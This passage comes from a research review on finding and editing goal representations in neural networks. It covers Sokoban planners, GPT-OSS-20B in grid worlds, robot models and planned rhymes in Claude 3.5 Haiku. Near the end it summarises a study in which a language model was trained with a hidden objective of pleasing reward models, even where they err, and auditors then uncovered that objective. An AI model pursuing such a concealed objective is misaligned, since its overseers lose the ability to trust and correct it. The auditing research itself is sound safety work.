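Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler form of the plan in a similar network. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 represent future movements of the player or the boxes. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel represents a future move to the right from that square. Wiping the values that these 59 channels carried over from the previous step lowered the proportion of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, and wiping 37 randomly chosen movement channels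 lowered it by 41.3 per cent.

They then edited channels over 10,000 moves, trying each time to make the network choose a different move.

| What the edited channels represent | Edits that produced the intended move |
|---|---|
| The next move, repeated at every square | 99.7% |
| The next move, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Future movements of boxes and player | 88.1% |
| Future movements of boxes | 86.3% |
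| Future movements of the player | 53.2% |

Edits based on probes scored 82.5 per cent for boxes and 20.7 per cent for the player. The player score is low partly because these channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves where the player was pushing one.

The channels nearest the output score highest, but they are the least like goals. An experimenter who overwrote the output itself would score 100 per cent but would not learn why the network moves as it does. A goal variable will usually score lower on a test of the next move than on a test of where the network ends up.

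Persistence also helps to distinguish a goal from an upcoming action. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), which looks for sub-goals inside language models that write code, adopts Cohen and Levesque's requirement that an agent keep a goal until the agent achieves it or finds it impossible, and then drop it. The next-move channels in the Sokoban network fail this test because they change at every step. The movement channels last longer, but the network erases each planned move after making it. By the same requirement, a variable for the choice of target should stay the same throughout a journey, including any detour, and then change.

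The Sokoban network does not obviously have such a variable. Taufeeque and colleagues traced how its weights build a plan. Some weights start paths at the boxes and targets, others extend the paths one square at a time, and walls produce negative values that cut off dead ends. When the researchers forced the values near one such wall to be positive, the network planned a route through it. When they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starts.

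On this account, the aim of getting boxes to targets lies in weights that are the same in every level, and is a standing goal in Chalmers's sense. To vary it, an experimenter could change the weights that start paths at targets to respond to some other object, and check that the rest of the planning still works. If the network then pushed boxes to that object in new levels, this would be direct evidence that a goal in the weights causes the moves.

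The network also tends to take the shorter of two routes, although it has no variable for length. Its training subtracted 0.1 from the reward at every step, but the movement channels do not record path length. The network favours shorter paths because they connect a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, a learned system that pursues goals by internal reasoning. If so, it has at least one stable preference that no edit to a single activation would reverse.

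### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model received a grid as text, with a symbol for each square, and instructions to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. It wrote out its reasoning and then chose one move at a time. The grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and in layout from open floors to mazes.

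Much of this work is about behaviour. Arghal and colleagues reflected each grid, rotated it, swapped its rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal, none of which makes the task harder. Across 300 pairs of grids, no transformation made a statistically significant difference to any of their measures. This is evidence against the model habitually going to a particular side or corner, as the cheese network does, but it doesn't prove that the transformations have no effect.

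The model was less reliable when the grid contained a key. It always solved grids in which it needed a key to open a door. But when there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

Adding the key is a clean intervention on the grid, so the key certainly affected the model's behaviour. One could say the model has a second goal of collecting keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest instead that it has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and doesn't always suppress the association when it is irrelevant. The behavioural results fit both descriptions. An internal variable that made the model seek out keys by different routes would be evidence of a second goal, while many separate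 responses to nearby keys would favour a learned association.

#### What probes could read

Rajcic and Søgaard failed to read tasks from raw weights, but Arghal and colleagues had more success with activations. A non-linear probe correctly identified the contents of a square about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe on 11 × 11 grids. It tended to mark several squares around the goal's true position, and its top prediction was less than two squares off on average. Another probe correctly predicted the model's first move 66.5 per cent of the time from activations after the reasoning, and 41.5 per cent from those before it.

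Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's mistakes against the map that the probe had decoded. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the true grid were right in the decoded one. They infer that many failures came from a faulty map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

However, between 61 and 87 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the decoded grid were right in the true one, depending on the size of the grid. Overall, 86.9 per cent of the model's moves were right in the true grid, compared with 82.5 per cent in the decoded one. The model therefore probably uses more than the decoded map to choose its moves. More moves were right when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but extra positions also make a move more likely to be right by chance.

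#### What happened when the researchers changed the map

The best evidence on causes comes from a preliminary experiment by Arghal and colleagues, reported in an appendix. They made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. They kept only pairs where the two grids shared no correct move and the model chose correctly on both. They then copied activations from one run into the other at one of four places: all the text of the grid, only the squares that differed, the end of the prompt, or the end of the reasoning.

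| Layers copied | Result |
|---|---|
| One layer (7, 15 or 23) | the move changed in 0 of 456 runs |
| All layers | always effective in changing the move |
| Control pairs in which the move should stay the same | the move stayed the same in 144 of 144 runs |

Arghal and colleagues report in the main text that copying all the layers worked only at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its move.

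Replacing the activations at every layer succeeds, but it does not isolate a variable for the goal's position. The model gets its information about the grid from the activations at the grid's text, so replacing every layer there is almost the same as showing it the other grid. Replacing every layer immediately before the move copies in a finished calculation, so the model has to give the other run's answer.

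The failures are more interesting because the probes could read the map at two of the four places. None of the 456 runs succeeded, which would rule out a success rate above about 0.7 per cent for edits of this kind if the runs were independent. But the later layers may have had other sources for the original position. When the experimenters replaced layer 15 at the text of the grid, for example, the model could still use information already passed on from earlier layers. After the reasoning, it could also look back at what it had written. A failed edit at one layer therefore doesn't show that the represented position has no effect.

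Another experiment supports the idea that the written reasoning matters. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports edits to the activations at up to the last 12 tokens (words or parts of words) of a model's reasoning, where probes could easily detect how settled the model was on an action. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Copying a small part of the activations from another run never produced the intended action, and copying all of them did so in 20.8 per cent of pairs at the best layer tested. Changing the text of the reasoning, by contrast, had strong effects.

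If a model writes "the goal is to the right, so I should go right" and then reads its own text, its decision depends partly on that text. An edit that doesn't change the text leaves the old decision there for the model to read. To change the target in such a model, an experimenter may have to make the edit before the reasoning starts, let the model write new reasoning, and see where it goes over many moves.

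Even if the experiment by Arghal and colleagues had succeeded, it would have changed only the position of the agent or the goal. To vary the choice of target, one could put two marked squares in the same grid, tell the model to reach one in some runs and the other in the rest, and copy activations between the two sets of runs. The grid would stay the same, so a change of destination couldn't come from a change to the map.

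### Attempts to change which target a network pursues

Some recent experiments on robots come closer to this. They use models that take in camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the cup" and output movements. *STAGE* (2026) tested one such model, OpenVLA, on 100 pairs of examples with different targets. In each pair, it copied the activations at layer 16 from one example into the other. A probe could read the target from these activations.

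The edit moved the robot's action towards the one for the other target in only 37 per cent of examples. On average, it moved the action a considerable distance (1.135) but left it slightly further from the intended action than before (1.344 compared with 1.290). An experimenter who recorded only whether the action changed would have counted this as a success. *STAGE* points out that the result doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, and that it concerns only one layer.

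*ManipScope* (2026) reports a similar outcome from replacing a robot model's representation of the near future with one from a run that had a different target. The commands to the robot's joints changed by an average of 0.030 radians, or about 1.7 degrees. The commanded position shifted towards the other run's target by 0.56 millimetres, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.02 to 1.30, so there may have been no shift. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose part of it after seeing the first results.

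Both experiments show why an edit needs a score for direction as well as size. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes a suitable measure. It reconstructs the robot's path from its commands and compares the edited path with both the original path and a reference path. It also keeps the random noise in the model's actions the same across runs, so noise can't explain a difference between them.

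The clearest success at changing an end point comes from poetry. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" were already active before the second line began. Having detected this plan, they then intervened on it. Suppressing the features made the model end the line with "habit", and putting in features for "green" instead made it write a different line that led up to "green".

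This resembles changing G from A to B, because the model changed the earlier words in the line as well as the last one. Simply raising the probability of "green" would more likely have produced the word at once. The planned word is a goal only in a limited sense, since the model uses it for just one line. Taufeeque and colleagues also describe the explanations in this work as local, meaning that each holds only for its own prompt. The work is therefore good evidence that a represented end point can cause the steps that lead to it, but only over a very short range.

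Samuel Marks and others, also in 2025, studied something much closer to a goal in the everyday sense. They trained a language model to have the hidden objective of pleasing the systems that score answers during training, even where those systems make mistakes. Teams of auditors who didn't know the objective then tried to discover it, and most of them did. The auditors only had to detect the objective, and could do so without changing anything inside the model.

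The only intervention on the objective was the training that produced it, and that intervention was not surgical. The training could have created one variable that governs many kinds of answer, or many separate habits that all score well on the same scoring systems. To find out which, a researcher could edit a feature that the audit had linked to the objective and check whether the related behaviours all changed together, including some that were not used to identify the feature.

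### How the experiments compare with the conditions

Any variable that the researchers edited inside a network is distinct from the behaviour, because they could have overwritten the output separately. The table therefore leaves out distinctness and covers the other four conditions. "Undecided" means that the edit failed in a way that doesn't clearly count against the variable.

| Experiment | What the edit varied | Proper intervention | Indifference to low-level detail | Invariance | Modularity |
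|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze network, cheese channels | the target's location | partly met; the channels carry other information too | partly met; 11% of moves changed with the cheese in the same place | partly met; weaker far from the usual route | untested |
| Maze network, top-right vector | possibly the choice of target | doubtful; may change the represented layout | untested | partly met; adding works, subtracting doesn't | untested |
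| Sokoban, edits with probes | the route | mostly met; part of the edit may act like a wall | partly met; several probes and layers work, to different degrees | mostly met, in specially designed levels | mostly met; the network still solves the level |
| Sokoban, movement channels | the planned moves | mostly met | untested | met for the next move, over 10,000 moves | untested |
| GPT-OSS-20B, one layer | the agent's or goal's location | undecided; no effect in 456 runs | untested | untested | untested |
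| GPT-OSS-20B, all layers | nearly the whole input, or the finished answer | failed, as an edit to one variable | untested | untested beyond 7 × 7 grids | untested |
| Language model agents, end of reasoning | the chosen action | undecided; steering no better than a random edit | untested | untested | untested |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | the choice of target | undecided; actions changed, but not towards the new target | untested | untested | untested |
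| Robot model, near-future representation | the choice of target | undecided; any shift was tiny | untested | untested | untested |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, planned rhyme | the word a line leads up to | mostly met | untested | partly met; explanations valid only for their own prompts | partly met; the new line still leads up to its last word |
| Model with a hidden objective | nothing inside the trained model | no intervention; detection only | untested | untested | untested |
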